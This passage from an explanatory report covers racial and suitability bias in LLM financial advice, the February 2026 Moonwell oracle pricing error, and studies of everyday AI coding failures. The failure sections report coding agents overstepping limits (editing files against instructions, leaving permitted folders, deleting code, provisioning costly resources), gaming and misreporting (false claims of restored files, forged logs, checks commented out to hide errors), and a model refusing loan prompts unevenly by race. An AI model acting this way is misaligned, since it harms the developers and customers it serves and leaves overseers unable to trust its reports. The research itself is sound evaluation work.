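Heavy reliance on one factor can be reasonable. For accounts with tax advantages, the main influence on GPT-4o was whether the client was saving for education, with a share of 84%, and one of the products was a college savings plan. Ross and Lo argue that no sensible rule for dividing a person's money could depend almost wholly on one questionnaire item, especially one that people answer inconsistently and more boldly when markets are rising. They don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone. They also cite an earlier study of 32 models by Fieberg and colleagues, who found the same strong response to stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Portfolio theory gives risk preference a central place, so some of the weight is justified, but the low weight of income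 and time horizon is harder to defend.

Averages over 1,000 clients can also mislead in the other direction. A pressing need for cash might matter a great deal to a few clients and hardly at all to the rest. Its average weight would then be small even if the model handled those few correctly. Ross and Lo's figures would not distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the need.

Taha Choukhmane of MIT judged AI advice more favourably overall. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that people who followed AI advice would move closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, adds that the advice encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age. But it often fails to adjust properly to a shock such as unemployment. The two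 sets of findings are compatible, because standard advice to save more and diversify would help many people who now do neither but can still go badly wrong for someone who has just lost their job.

### Mortgage applications that differ only in race

American lenders may not use race to decide on a loan, although they collect it for later analysis. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would ignore it. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). All six versions of an application had the same income, loan amount, property value, existing debts and state. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, received each of the 6,000 versions with no memory of the others. It had to reply with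 1 for approval or 0 for denial, and an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

They analysed the replies with a regression:

reply = a × credit score + b × Black + loan effect + error

"Black" is 1 for applications labelled Black and 0 for those labelled white. The loan effect gives each of the 1,000 loans its own starting level, which accounts for everything its six versions have in common. So b is the average difference between two applications that are identical except for the label.

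Labeling an applicant "Black" rather than "white" lowered the approval rate by 8.5 percentage points and raised the interest rate by 0.35 percentage points. The model approved about 91% of applications overall, so the approval gap corresponds to roughly 95% of the white versions and 87% of the Black ones. Bowen and colleagues also varied the credit score, which let them compare the effect of race with the effect of a lower score. The label "Black" reduced the chance of approval as much as a drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's score, and raised the interest rate as much as a drop of about 30 points.

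The gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the rate gap was 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years, or $99 a month. Applicants labelled Hispanic also did worse than those with no label, though by less. Applicants aged 70 paid 17 basis points more than those aged 30. There was no clear difference between men and women.

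Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI received the same prompts. All eight models recommended higher rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more, partly because Meta's Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone. Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer, on the grounds that race should play no part in lending. Even after up to ten attempts, it gave a usable reply to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about white applicants. A lender that relied on this apparent safeguard against discrimination would have left more Black applicants than white applicants waiting for an answer. When the model did reply, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants.

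Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that lenders are unlikely to put race in a prompt, but a chatbot that serves bank customers will usually see their names and addresses. When distinctively Black or white names replaced the race label, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap to 10 basis points. When the only signal of race was a city chosen for its high or low share of Black residents, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

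*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, puts the gap in actual lenders' denials at 1 to 2 percentage points after accounting for observable risk. Unobserved risk factors explain at least part of that gap. The model's gap was several times as large as the lenders' with an explicit label, and about the same size with names.

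Bowen and colleagues tested whether Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same credit data, which could give lenders a business reason, though still an illegal one, to charge them extra interest. In 1,000 real loans whose later repayment they could follow, they found no significant difference in missed payments between Black and white borrowers, and no racial gap in what lenders charged after accounting for credit risk. The model's rates also showed no such gap when the prompt left out race, but when the prompt included it, the model recommended higher rates for Black borrowers with the same credit quality. Lenders had already approved all of these loans, so the check does not cover applicants they turned away.

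### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues first tried to remedy these gaps by adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions. This eliminated the approval gap at every credit score and reduced the rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending laws helped less, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap, even though the text of those laws is public and very probably in the training data.

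The clause is easy to add and worth including, but it still leaves a 14-basis-point surcharge for race. A lender that added it and checked only approvals would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem. Leaving race out of the prompt removes the explicit label, but names and cities can still signal race. Asking the model whether it discriminates doesn't help. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it answered that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals".

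These results may not hold for the models that lenders use now. The eight models were the most advanced available in April 2024, and Bowen and colleagues (2026) still used GPT-4 Turbo for the main results in the slides for their January talk. The approval gap could have shrunk since then, but progress alone is a weak reason to expect that, because in 2024 the larger Claude model had a wider gap than the smaller one. Vereckey reports from the MIT research that differences in prompts can also make advice vary with users' gender, financial literacy and experience with language models.

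### Why one file looks reasonable

Suppose a compliance officer at a bank reviews one application with a credit score of 640 and a recommended rate of 5.5%, which is plausible for that score. The officer can't see that the same applicant would have got 5% with a different word on the form, because nobody ran the model on that version. Comparing one pair of such applications might not reveal a difference either. The model could only choose rates in half-point steps, so an average gap of 0.35 points means that many pairs probably got the same rate while others differed by half a point or more.

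A portfolio that ignores most of a client's circumstances is just as hard to spot. In an invented example, a 34-year-old who describes herself as an aggressive investor gets a recommendation to hold 80% in stocks. She won't need the money for 30 years, so this is sensible. The adviser's firm then changes one fact at a time and asks again:

| Change to the profile | Recommended share in stocks |
|---|---|
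| None | 80% |
| She needs the money in three years | 75% |
| She has large debts and no savings | 80% |
| She calls herself conservative | 25% |

Each recommendation would come with a fluent explanation that mentions her age and goals. Only comparing the recommendations shows that a three-year deadline changed the advice by 5 points, while one word about her attitude changed it by 55.

In both tests, the tester alters a fact and checks whether the reply changes. Any consistent change is an error in a paired test for race, where the fact must not matter, while a reply that barely changes is an error in a varied test for suitability, where the fact should matter. Neither test needs a correct answer for comparison, which is useful in finance because experts disagree about the right portfolio and may disagree about the right interest rate.

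A paired test needs enough applications to distinguish a real gap from chance. Bowen and colleagues calculated that they needed 962 applications per group to detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in approvals, so they used 1,000 loans. The test also needs a control for random variation. Bowen and colleagues set their models to the least random mode. Another way is to repeat identical prompts, as Lee and colleagues did for decision flips. The test should also include the names, addresses and other details that customers supply, because a model that passes with an explicit label might still respond to a surname.

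Such a test costs little because it needs only a few thousand short prompts, and it can run before any customer sees the system. The lender or advice firm has to repeat the test when it changes the model, the prompt or the tools. In Ross and Lo's results, requiring a web search raised the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-5.4 Mini's stock allocations from 53.5% to 62.5%. A firm that had tested the system only without search would have missed this change. If a lender finds a gap and uses the system anyway, it can hardly call the resulting higher rates an accident.

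## The Moonwell price error of February 2026

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lender whose software makes every loan and decides when to sell a borrower's security, and no employee can question these decisions before they take effect. On 15 February 2026, an update to that software priced a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and automated traders took more than a thousand of these tokens from borrowers. The loss quickly became a standard example of harm from AI-written code because an AI coding assistant had worked on the update, but the evidence that the assistant made the error is weak.

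### How an automated lender works

Moonwell runs on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions by fixed rules. Some customers deposit tokens to earn interest, and others borrow those tokens. Borrowers must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan, because the lender doesn't know who they are and can't pursue them if they fail to repay. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* puts the assets Moonwell holds at about $90 million, down from a peak of $380 million in August 2025.

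The lending program gets its prices from a price oracle, the component that tells it what each asset is worth. It uses them to calculate a health factor for every loan:

Health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

The threshold is a percentage that the lender sets for each asset. Morpho's *Liquidation* explains that at Morpho, a comparable lender, anyone may liquidate a loan once its health factor drops below 1. The liquidator repays some of the debt and takes collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Bots compete to do this first. In an ordinary market fall, liquidation protects depositors because somebody repays the loan while the collateral still covers it. Any debt left after the collateral is gone is bad debt, and the lender or its depositors bear the loss.

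### The missing factor

The token in question was cbETH, which the crypto exchange Coinbase issues to customers who stake ether, that is, lock it up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. Because the rewards accumulate, one cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether. Its dollar price is therefore

Dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) = 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200

where $1,964 is the ether price that the other two figures imply. Moonwell already had a component, called a composite oracle, to multiply two feeds in this way. An earlier audit by the security firm Halborn, *Contracts V2 Updates*, lists it among the programs that the auditors examined.

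The update took effect at 18:01 UTC under MIP-X43, a proposal that holders of Moonwell's voting token had approved. It was meant to change who profits from liquidations without changing any asset's price. When a price update makes a loan eligible for liquidation, the first bot to react can profit. A proposal on Moonwell's governance pages describes an earlier "wrapper" around the oracle that held back each new price for ten seconds unless a liquidator paid to use it sooner, so that the lender kept part of the profit. MIP-X43 extended such wrappers to all remaining markets on two blockchains, Base and Optimism.

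BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) traces the error to one entry in a configuration file. For cbETH on Base, the file listed the feed for the exchange rate between cbETH and ether instead of the composite oracle. The feed worked correctly, and Chainlink, which provides it, labels it on the public page *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate* as an exchange rate quoted in ether. Moonwell's program treated the rate of 1.12 as a price in dollars, so its price for cbETH was too low by a factor of about 1,964.

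### A whole token for about a dollar

Liquidium, another crypto lender, publishes the arithmetic of a liquidation. Before fees, it comes to

Collateral taken = debt repaid × (1 + bonus) ÷ oracle price

With a 10% bonus and the correct price, a liquidator who repays $2,000 receives 2,000 × 1.10 ÷ 2,200 = 1 token. If the oracle price is $1.12, the same token costs 1.12 ÷ 1.10 = $1.02. An invented borrower with 10 cbETH and a debt of $11,000 shows what follows, assuming a threshold of 80% and no limit on how much collateral one liquidation can take:

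| | Correct price | Wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral value in the program | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Health factor | 1.6 | Below 0.001 |
| Cost of taking all 10 tokens | Liquidation not allowed | $10.18 |
| Debt afterwards | $11,000, fully covered | $10,989.82, with no collateral |

The bot gains almost $21,990. The borrower, who had done nothing risky, keeps the $11,000 they borrowed and has no reason to repay it, so they lose about $11,000 overall. The lender is left with the remaining $10,990 as bad debt.

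Rekt's *Moonwell*, the fullest account of the incident, reports that the first liquidations came in the same block (batch of blockchain transactions) as the update. Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, counted 1,096.317 cbETH, worth $2.44 million, seized by liquidators, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026).

A smaller group of users instead exploited the wrong price by borrowing cbETH. Someone who deposited $100 and could borrow up to 80% of it could have taken 80 ÷ 1.12 = 71 tokens, worth about $157,000, and never repaid the loan. Rekt puts the bad debt at $1,779,045. The largest parts were $1,033,393 owed in cbETH, $478,998 in a form of ether and $232,584 in a dollar-backed token. Liquidated borrowers had mostly used cbETH as collateral for loans in other assets, so the cbETH debt probably came from the second group. If so, a few opportunists who deliberately exploited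 an accidental error accounted for more than half of the bad debt.

### Four minutes to detect, five days to repair

Moonwell's monitoring picked up the wrong price, and within four minutes Anthias Labs had cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01 tokens. This stopped new loans of cbETH but did not affect existing loans, because the program kept comparing the collateral for those loans with the wrong price. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted by Protos, any correction to the oracle required "a five-day governance voting and timelock period, which could not be bypassed." A timelock is a compulsory wait between approving a change and carrying it out.

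CoinDesk described the error as lasting only minutes, which is misleading for borrowers. A later compensation plan covers liquidations up to 18 February, as reported in The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). According to the plan, 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million in total, or $14,800 each on average. At the plan's price of $2,200 per token, that is at least 1,218 cbETH, about 120 more than Anthias Labs counted. Liquidations after its count would explain the difference.

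The $2.68 million should not be added to the $1.78 million of bad debt, because the plan subtracts only the debt that liquidators repaid, not the debt that borrowers still owed after losing their collateral. In the invented example, it would record a loss of $21,990 for the borrower, although the lender bears half of that if the borrower never repays the remaining debt.

Moonwell proposed to pay about $310,000 at once from a treasury and the other $2.37 million from its future revenue over up to 12 months, subject to another vote. Borrowers would have received less than 12% of their money immediately, and the rest would have depended on how much business Moonwell could still attract.

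The waiting period delayed the repair, but it also gives voters time to block a hostile proposal. In March 2026, someone tried to take over an older Moonwell deployment by buying votes. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* puts the cost at about $1,800 and the money at risk at about $1.08 million. The proposal quickly reached the required turnout, but other holders still had days to vote against it, which instant execution would not have allowed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* adds that some people wanted the team to use an emergency power called the "Break Glass Guardian". For a pricing error, a narrower power would be enough, such as letting the risk manager suspend liquidations of a single asset for a few days without being able to move funds.

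### Whether Claude caused the error

The claim that AI was responsible began with Krum Pashov, a smart contract auditor. On 17 February, in a post reproduced by ForkLog, Pashov said that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code" and asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" software, meaning software that a person produces by prompting an AI with little attention to the code. The evidence was a line in the records of the code change, pull request 578, that named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also relies on the co-authorship.

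A co-author line shows that the model took part, but not which lines it wrote. Rekt lists Claude's contributions: a correction to how the code validated numbers, a way to avoid deploying the same oracle twice, the removal of an unused import and a stricter test for negative prices. The list doesn't include choosing the feed for cbETH. Rekt still concludes that the AI made the error, but that doesn't follow from the list, since a human could have picked the wrong feed and Claude tidied the code around it.

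The list does show that Claude missed the error while working very close to it. Claude's test only required each oracle's price to be greater than zero, so $1.12 passes. A second AI tool, GitHub's Copilot, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about the feed. Human reviewers then approved the change, as did token holders, with 99.1% of votes in favour. Few voters are likely to have read the configuration file, so the vote added little as a technical check.

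The auditor, Pashov, later took a milder view, accepting that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, but he criticised Moonwell for insufficient testing, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, a crypto trading company, argued that automated tests catch this kind of error whoever writes the code. Moonwell had tests, but none checked whether a price was plausible.

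AI may still have contributed indirectly. Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin warned that AI is very good at convincing programmers that their code is good. Clean formatting and careful handling of negative prices could have made reviewers less suspicious of the faulty line. Protos also reports that observers pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than 1,000 commits (saved code changes) in the past week. That is about six an hour around the clock, too many for anyone to review carefully. But neither point shows that a slower human team would have caught the error, and the number of commits doesn't show how many an AI wrote.

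Moonwell's earlier losses further weaken the case against AI. On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, the oracle's prices diverged from those on exchanges. According to Fechuky's proposal to Moonwell's token holders, *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*, an attacker posted borrowed funds as collateral, borrowed three tokens that the oracle undervalued, and sold them at the higher market price. This left about $1.7 million of bad debt. On 4 November, a feed priced a different staking token at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker exploited the price within 30 seconds. Security writer Rob Behnke (2025) estimates in *Explained* that the attacker took about $1 million.

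In November the feed itself reported an absurd rate, although Rekt attributes both the November and February incidents to the same missing multiplication. In both cases, Moonwell's program accepted an impossible price and acted on it. The three incidents produced about $7.2 million of bad debt in little more than four months. None of the accounts connects the first two with AI.

The accounts show that two AI tools and the people who reviewed the change failed to catch the error, but nobody has shown that Claude introduced it. In Hoffmann's scheme, the clearest mechanism is a failure of human oversight. The error was an accident in the wide sense, since nobody at Moonwell wanted it, but after two oracle failures the lender should have known that it needed a check on implausible prices.

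### The checks that would have stopped it

The cheapest check was a comparison before and after the update. MIP-X43 was not meant to change any price, so an engineer could have run it on a test copy of the blockchain and listed what each oracle reported:

| Asset | Price before | Price after | Largest change allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | $1,964 | $1,964 | 1% | Pass |
| cbETH | $2,200 | $1.12 | 1% | Fail |

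A comparison with a live market price would have given the same result and would also catch a feed that was already wrong before the update. Protos notes that, according to Ohtamaa, Claude can write such tests itself, but somebody at Moonwell still had to ask for one and make the deployment depend on it. A unit check would also have worked, because the feed's name in the configuration file, "cbETHETH_ORACLE", showed that it wasn't in dollars.

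These tests run before deployment, so they can't catch a feed that fails later, as in November. To catch that, the lending program needs to check for price jumps while it is running. For example, it could refuse any price more than 30% away from the last accepted one and suspend liquidations until a person has reviewed the price. Both the November price and the February price would have failed such a test. But crypto assets do sometimes lose a third of their value quickly, and suspending liquidations during a real fall leaves the lender with collateral that may no longer cover the loans.

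The direction of the bound also matters. In *Update price feeds in cWETHv3 on Base with CAPO implementation* (2025), Compound, another lender, describes an adapter it adopted for tokens like cbETH, which should gain value slowly against ether. The adapter protects against sudden rises, so it could have stopped the November error, but a limit on rises alone would not have blocked the price of $1.12.

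A second price source avoids some of this difficulty. The lender Gearbox, according to its *Health Factor & Risk*, rechecks a loan against a different price if liquidating it would leave bad debt, and allows the liquidation only if the borrower is also insolvent at that price. At Moonwell, taking a borrower's cbETH for a dollar per token almost always left bad debt, so this rule would have stopped most of the liquidations if the second price had not come from the same wrong feed.

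Safety bounds also need testing, as an error at the lender Aave showed in March 2026. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, reports that two settings of a bound like Compound's did not match, so the oracle priced a staking token 2.85% below its true rate. Many borrowers had loans so close to the limit that this small gap triggered about $26 million of liquidations. The borrowers probably lost far less than that, because liquidators had to pay close to the true value for the collateral they took. At Moonwell, by contrast, liquidators paid about a dollar for each $2,200 token.

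## What goes wrong when AI writes code in everyday work

Moonwell's wrong price passed its test because the test only checked whether the price was above zero. Code like this is fragile, meaning that it passes its tests but fails under conditions they don't cover. People have always written fragile code, but a developer who wrote every line has some idea of what the tests miss. One who accepted several hundred lines from a coding assistant may know only that the tests passed.

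In an invented example, a developer asks an assistant to add small product pictures to an online shop. The new code starts with this line:

`from PIL import Image`

PIL is part of Pillow, a real and widely used image library, unlike the invented packages that models sometimes import. The developer's laptop has Pillow from an earlier project, so the tests pass there. The live server installs only the libraries on a list that comes with the shop's code, and nobody added Pillow to it. When the server loads the new version, it stops with the error "No module named 'PIL'" and the shop goes offline. Running the same tests on a freshly built copy of the server would have revealed the missing library within minutes.

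Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports from its client work that AI-written code may pass the tests of a single component and then fail when it has to work with shared data, old interfaces or unwritten agreements between services.

### 547 failures that developers reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is the most detailed collection of failures in ordinary coding work. It starts from 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports filed by users) about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety problem, which left 789. Three people then read those and removed installation errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs with no effect on operations. They confirmed 547 failures, all cases of unintended harm during normal work.

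The researchers sorted the failures into 33 types. One report could belong to several types, so the counts overlap. These are the five most common:

| What the agent did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | Changed a configuration file after an order to leave existing code alone |
| Destroyed code, data or files | 134 | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 that did not work |
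| Got around an access limit | 100 | Left its permitted folder and edited another project's files |
| Lost track of earlier facts or rules | 89 | Relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed rebuilding a login system that worked |
| Claimed work without evidence of having done it | 86 | Said it had undone a change that was still in place |

Al Hasan and Biswas graded severity from 1 to 5. They rated 150 failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning people could repair the damage only with a lot of manual work. Together, these 326 failures made up 60% of the total. A wasted $2,400 counts as critical, which is a low threshold for a bank but suits a single developer or a small firm.

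The most common effect, in 411 cases, was a degraded system, which includes crashes of live services. There were 170 data losses, 101 security breaches and 48 financial losses. Many failures had more than one effect.

None of the 547 reports is labelled "brittle configuration", the scheme's type for scripts that depend on one particular environment. Fragile code may not be rare, though, because a report about code that crashed outside the developer's machine could easily be labelled as a broken instruction or a misused library instead.

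### An altered configuration and an unnoticed bill

One of the reports, dated 30 September 2025, concerns a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. The developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to patch the service and wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed the configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had restored the file and that a comparison with the earlier version showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

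On the same job, the agent had also added a library for Amazon's file storage without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. The service crashed with the error "DOMParser is not defined" because the library needed DOMParser, a tool for reading structured text that web browsers provide but Cloudflare's environment did not. The developer had to hurriedly restore an earlier version and lost several hours.

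Each problem had its own simple check. Write protection on the configuration file would have blocked the unwanted edit. A staging run on Cloudflare's own environment would have shown the crash before it reached the live service. The developer could test the claim about the restored file by running one command that lists the differences between two versions.

In the other case, a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud for a development dataset of only 35 megabytes. The agent did not check the size of the data, the price list or what the developer already had. It created an enterprise database at $375 a month, along with duplicate hosting and storage. Everything worked, but six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

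The database accounts for about $2,250 of that, or $12.50 a day. A $50 spending alert would have gone off on the fourth day. No software test would have found the mistake, because the database worked correctly.

### Reports of work that never happened

When an agent falsely reports that its work is finished, a small error can go on to do serious damage because the developer stops looking for problems. Besides the 86 unsupported claims, Al Hasan and Biswas counted 53 cases of forged evidence, such as invented logs, and 50 in which an agent presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound. In one of those 50 cases, the agent called its code ready for production although it contained 16 serious flaws that would let an attacker insert commands into database queries.

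Some agents removed the symptom of a fault without fixing it. One agent, assigned to fix an error caused by mismatched data types, turned the checking code into comments, which the computer ignores, so the error message disappeared but the mismatch remained. Another agent's rewrite crashed a data collection program, and the agent then shifted the blame by producing a false history of code changes.

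Al Hasan and Biswas call unsupported claims "deception", but say they use the word to describe the output, not the model's intent. They suggest that agents pursue visible signs of success, such as a program that compiles, and neglect the real goal. Some of the evidence comes from agents later admitting, for example, to "taking shortcuts". That is weak evidence, since a model that misreports its work may also misreport its reasons. Public reports also rarely include the internal record of what the agent did. The researchers attributed nine of 15 sampled failures to the model and six to the software around it, but the sample is too small to say much about the other failures.

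The same remedy applies whatever the cause. Al Hasan and Biswas propose that a coding tool should accept an agent's claim that it has finished a task only with evidence, such as the commands that ran, the changed lines and the state of the system afterwards. Since some agents forged logs, the tool has to record this evidence itself rather than take it from the agent's message.

### Why the reports give no failure rate

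To know how often coding agents fail, one would need

Failure rate = (tasks that ended in a failure) ÷ (all tasks attempted)

Public reports can't show how often these tools fail, because they include only some of the failures and omit the total number of tasks. Of the 16,586 issues, 547 (3.3%) described a confirmed safety failure, but that is a share of issues, not of tasks. Suppose that one tool draws 400 reports from 10 million tasks and another draws 40 from 200,000. The first has ten times as many reports, but the second has five times the reported failure rate, with 200 reports per million tasks against 40. For the same reason, the many reports about Claude Code don't show that it is worse than its competitors. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute them to its popularity and its busy issue page.

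The upper number is distorted too. Dramatic failures are more likely to be reported publicly than dull ones, which inflates the share rated high or critical. Companies often handle incidents internally, and unnoticed failures go unreported. The Azure incident, for example, is among the 547 only because the developer read the bill.

Comparisons between tasks have the same problem. More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that this is not a failure rate per task, but elsewhere they conclude that risk grows with an agent's power to change things. That is plausible, though developers may ask for bug fixes far more often than for documentation. The severity of failures within each task supports their conclusion better. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical,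 while more than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were milder.

### AI and human code side by side

Studies that compare AI and human code can measure how often flaws occur, because they count flaws in a known amount of code. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) examined more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder). The models' code was simpler and more repetitive than the human code, and it had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that make software hard to maintain.

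The gap looks smaller in code that real projects accepted. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that it inferred was probably AI-generated with matched human code. The two were similar in structure, though the AI code had more comments and other files reused it less. Which was more secure depended on the programming language. Developers had already chosen to keep this code, so they may have filtered out some of the worst output.

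A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before somebody merges it into the shared code. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. The same few weaknesses recurred, such as inefficient text-matching patterns, openings for injected commands and ways to reach files outside a permitted folder. Reviewers can check for these weaknesses, but the list doesn't show whether people would have made the same mistakes less often.

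*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI pull requests that nobody had commented on, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of security vulnerabilities. At that rate, about 15 in every thousand would raise or lower the number. A pull request with no net change could also have removed one vulnerability and added another.

### One company before and after

Later rework is harder to study because researchers must follow the same code and people for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of this kind at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineering output within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

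| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer and month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This does not seem to have let many more bad changes through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

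This is the best evidence against a collapse in quality, but it is incomplete. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The extra fixes may have repaired old defects that nobody had had time for, or new ones in AI-written code, and He and colleagues could not tell which. They also note that counting reversals misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. An oversized database like the one on Azure would not appear in this measure, because people don't reverse a change that seems to work.

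The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, so other firms may have a harder time.

### More changes and more failures

Even if AI-written changes fail no more often than human ones, a company that makes more of them can have more accidents, because

Failures = (number of changes) × (share of changes that fail)

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were reversed fell slightly, but the number of reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times its previous level. That increase matters because customers are affected by the total number of failures.

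The best-known data on this come from DORA, a Google research group that surveys software professionals every year. It measures throughput (how many changes a team delivers and how fast) and instability (how often releases go wrong). Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a paper from a vendor of development tools, compares two years of results. In 2024, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but Google Cloud reports that it was still associated with lower stability.

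Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) still relies on the 2025 survey. Out of ten outcomes in that survey, AI adoption was linked most strongly to individual effectiveness and second most strongly to instability. The effects are modest, at no more than about 0.2 on a standardised scale. Adoption was also linked to better code quality. Quality and instability can both rise if each change is a little better but there are too many changes for the later tests and reviews to handle, which is roughly Google's explanation.

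Google illustrates the cost with a calculator. The inputs below are its assumptions, not survey results:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 50 | 56 |
| Share that fail | 5% | 6% |
| Failures a year | 2.5 | 3.36 |
| Cost, at 4 hours per failure and $100,000 an hour | $1.0 million | $1.34 million |

With 12% more releases and one more failure per hundred releases, the cost of downtime rises by 34%. Whether the extra releases are worth that cost depends on how much they earn.

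Google sells AI coding tools and cloud services, so it gains if companies adopt AI. Its finding on instability runs against that interest, which makes it easier to believe. Its view that the instability is temporary while teams learn deserves more caution. AI adoption was linked to instability in both years, although many of the teams in the 2025 survey may have been at an early stage.

### Correlation and cause

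A link between AI adoption and instability doesn't show that one causes the other. DORA's estimate, as quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk, compares two people with the same traits, environment and processes, and predicts that the one with higher AI adoption will report more instability. This is a fair attempt to account for other differences, but it can only adjust for what the survey asked. A team under pressure to ship quickly might use more AI and also skip tests, or a team with an unstable product might turn to AI to keep up with repairs. Respondents also describe stability themselves, and their answers may differ from a log of outages.

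He and colleagues used a stronger design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of events that affected everyone, such as the target. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. With the gain in output this uncertain, a small change in quality would be very hard to detect.

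Vendors of development tools have much larger datasets, but these support weaker conclusions about cause:

- CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. Its 2026 report, as Thoughtworks describes it, covers 28 million automated runs. On the main version of the code, only 70.8% succeeded, the lowest share in five years. The decline came as AI use spread, but the figure covers all code, whoever wrote it. A failed run before release is also an error that the tests caught.
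- LinearB sells software for managing development teams. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish news report, gives its results for 2.7 million pull requests. In the best organisations, teams merged 79% of agents' proposals within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. Poor code could explain this, but so could neglect, because agents' proposals waited more than five times as long for review and often had no clear owner.
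- Atlassian, which sells tools for planning and tracking software work, surveyed 1,155 developers and other staff and 405 managers. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 65% of developers spend time correcting AI output that missed its goal. Atlassian itself warns that these are perceptions and that the correlations don't prove causes.

A trial that randomly assigned real tasks to developers with and without AI, then counted outages for a year, would provide stronger evidence than any of these studies. The randomised trials that He and colleagues cite measured how fast people finished tasks.

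### AI review, AI tests and newer models

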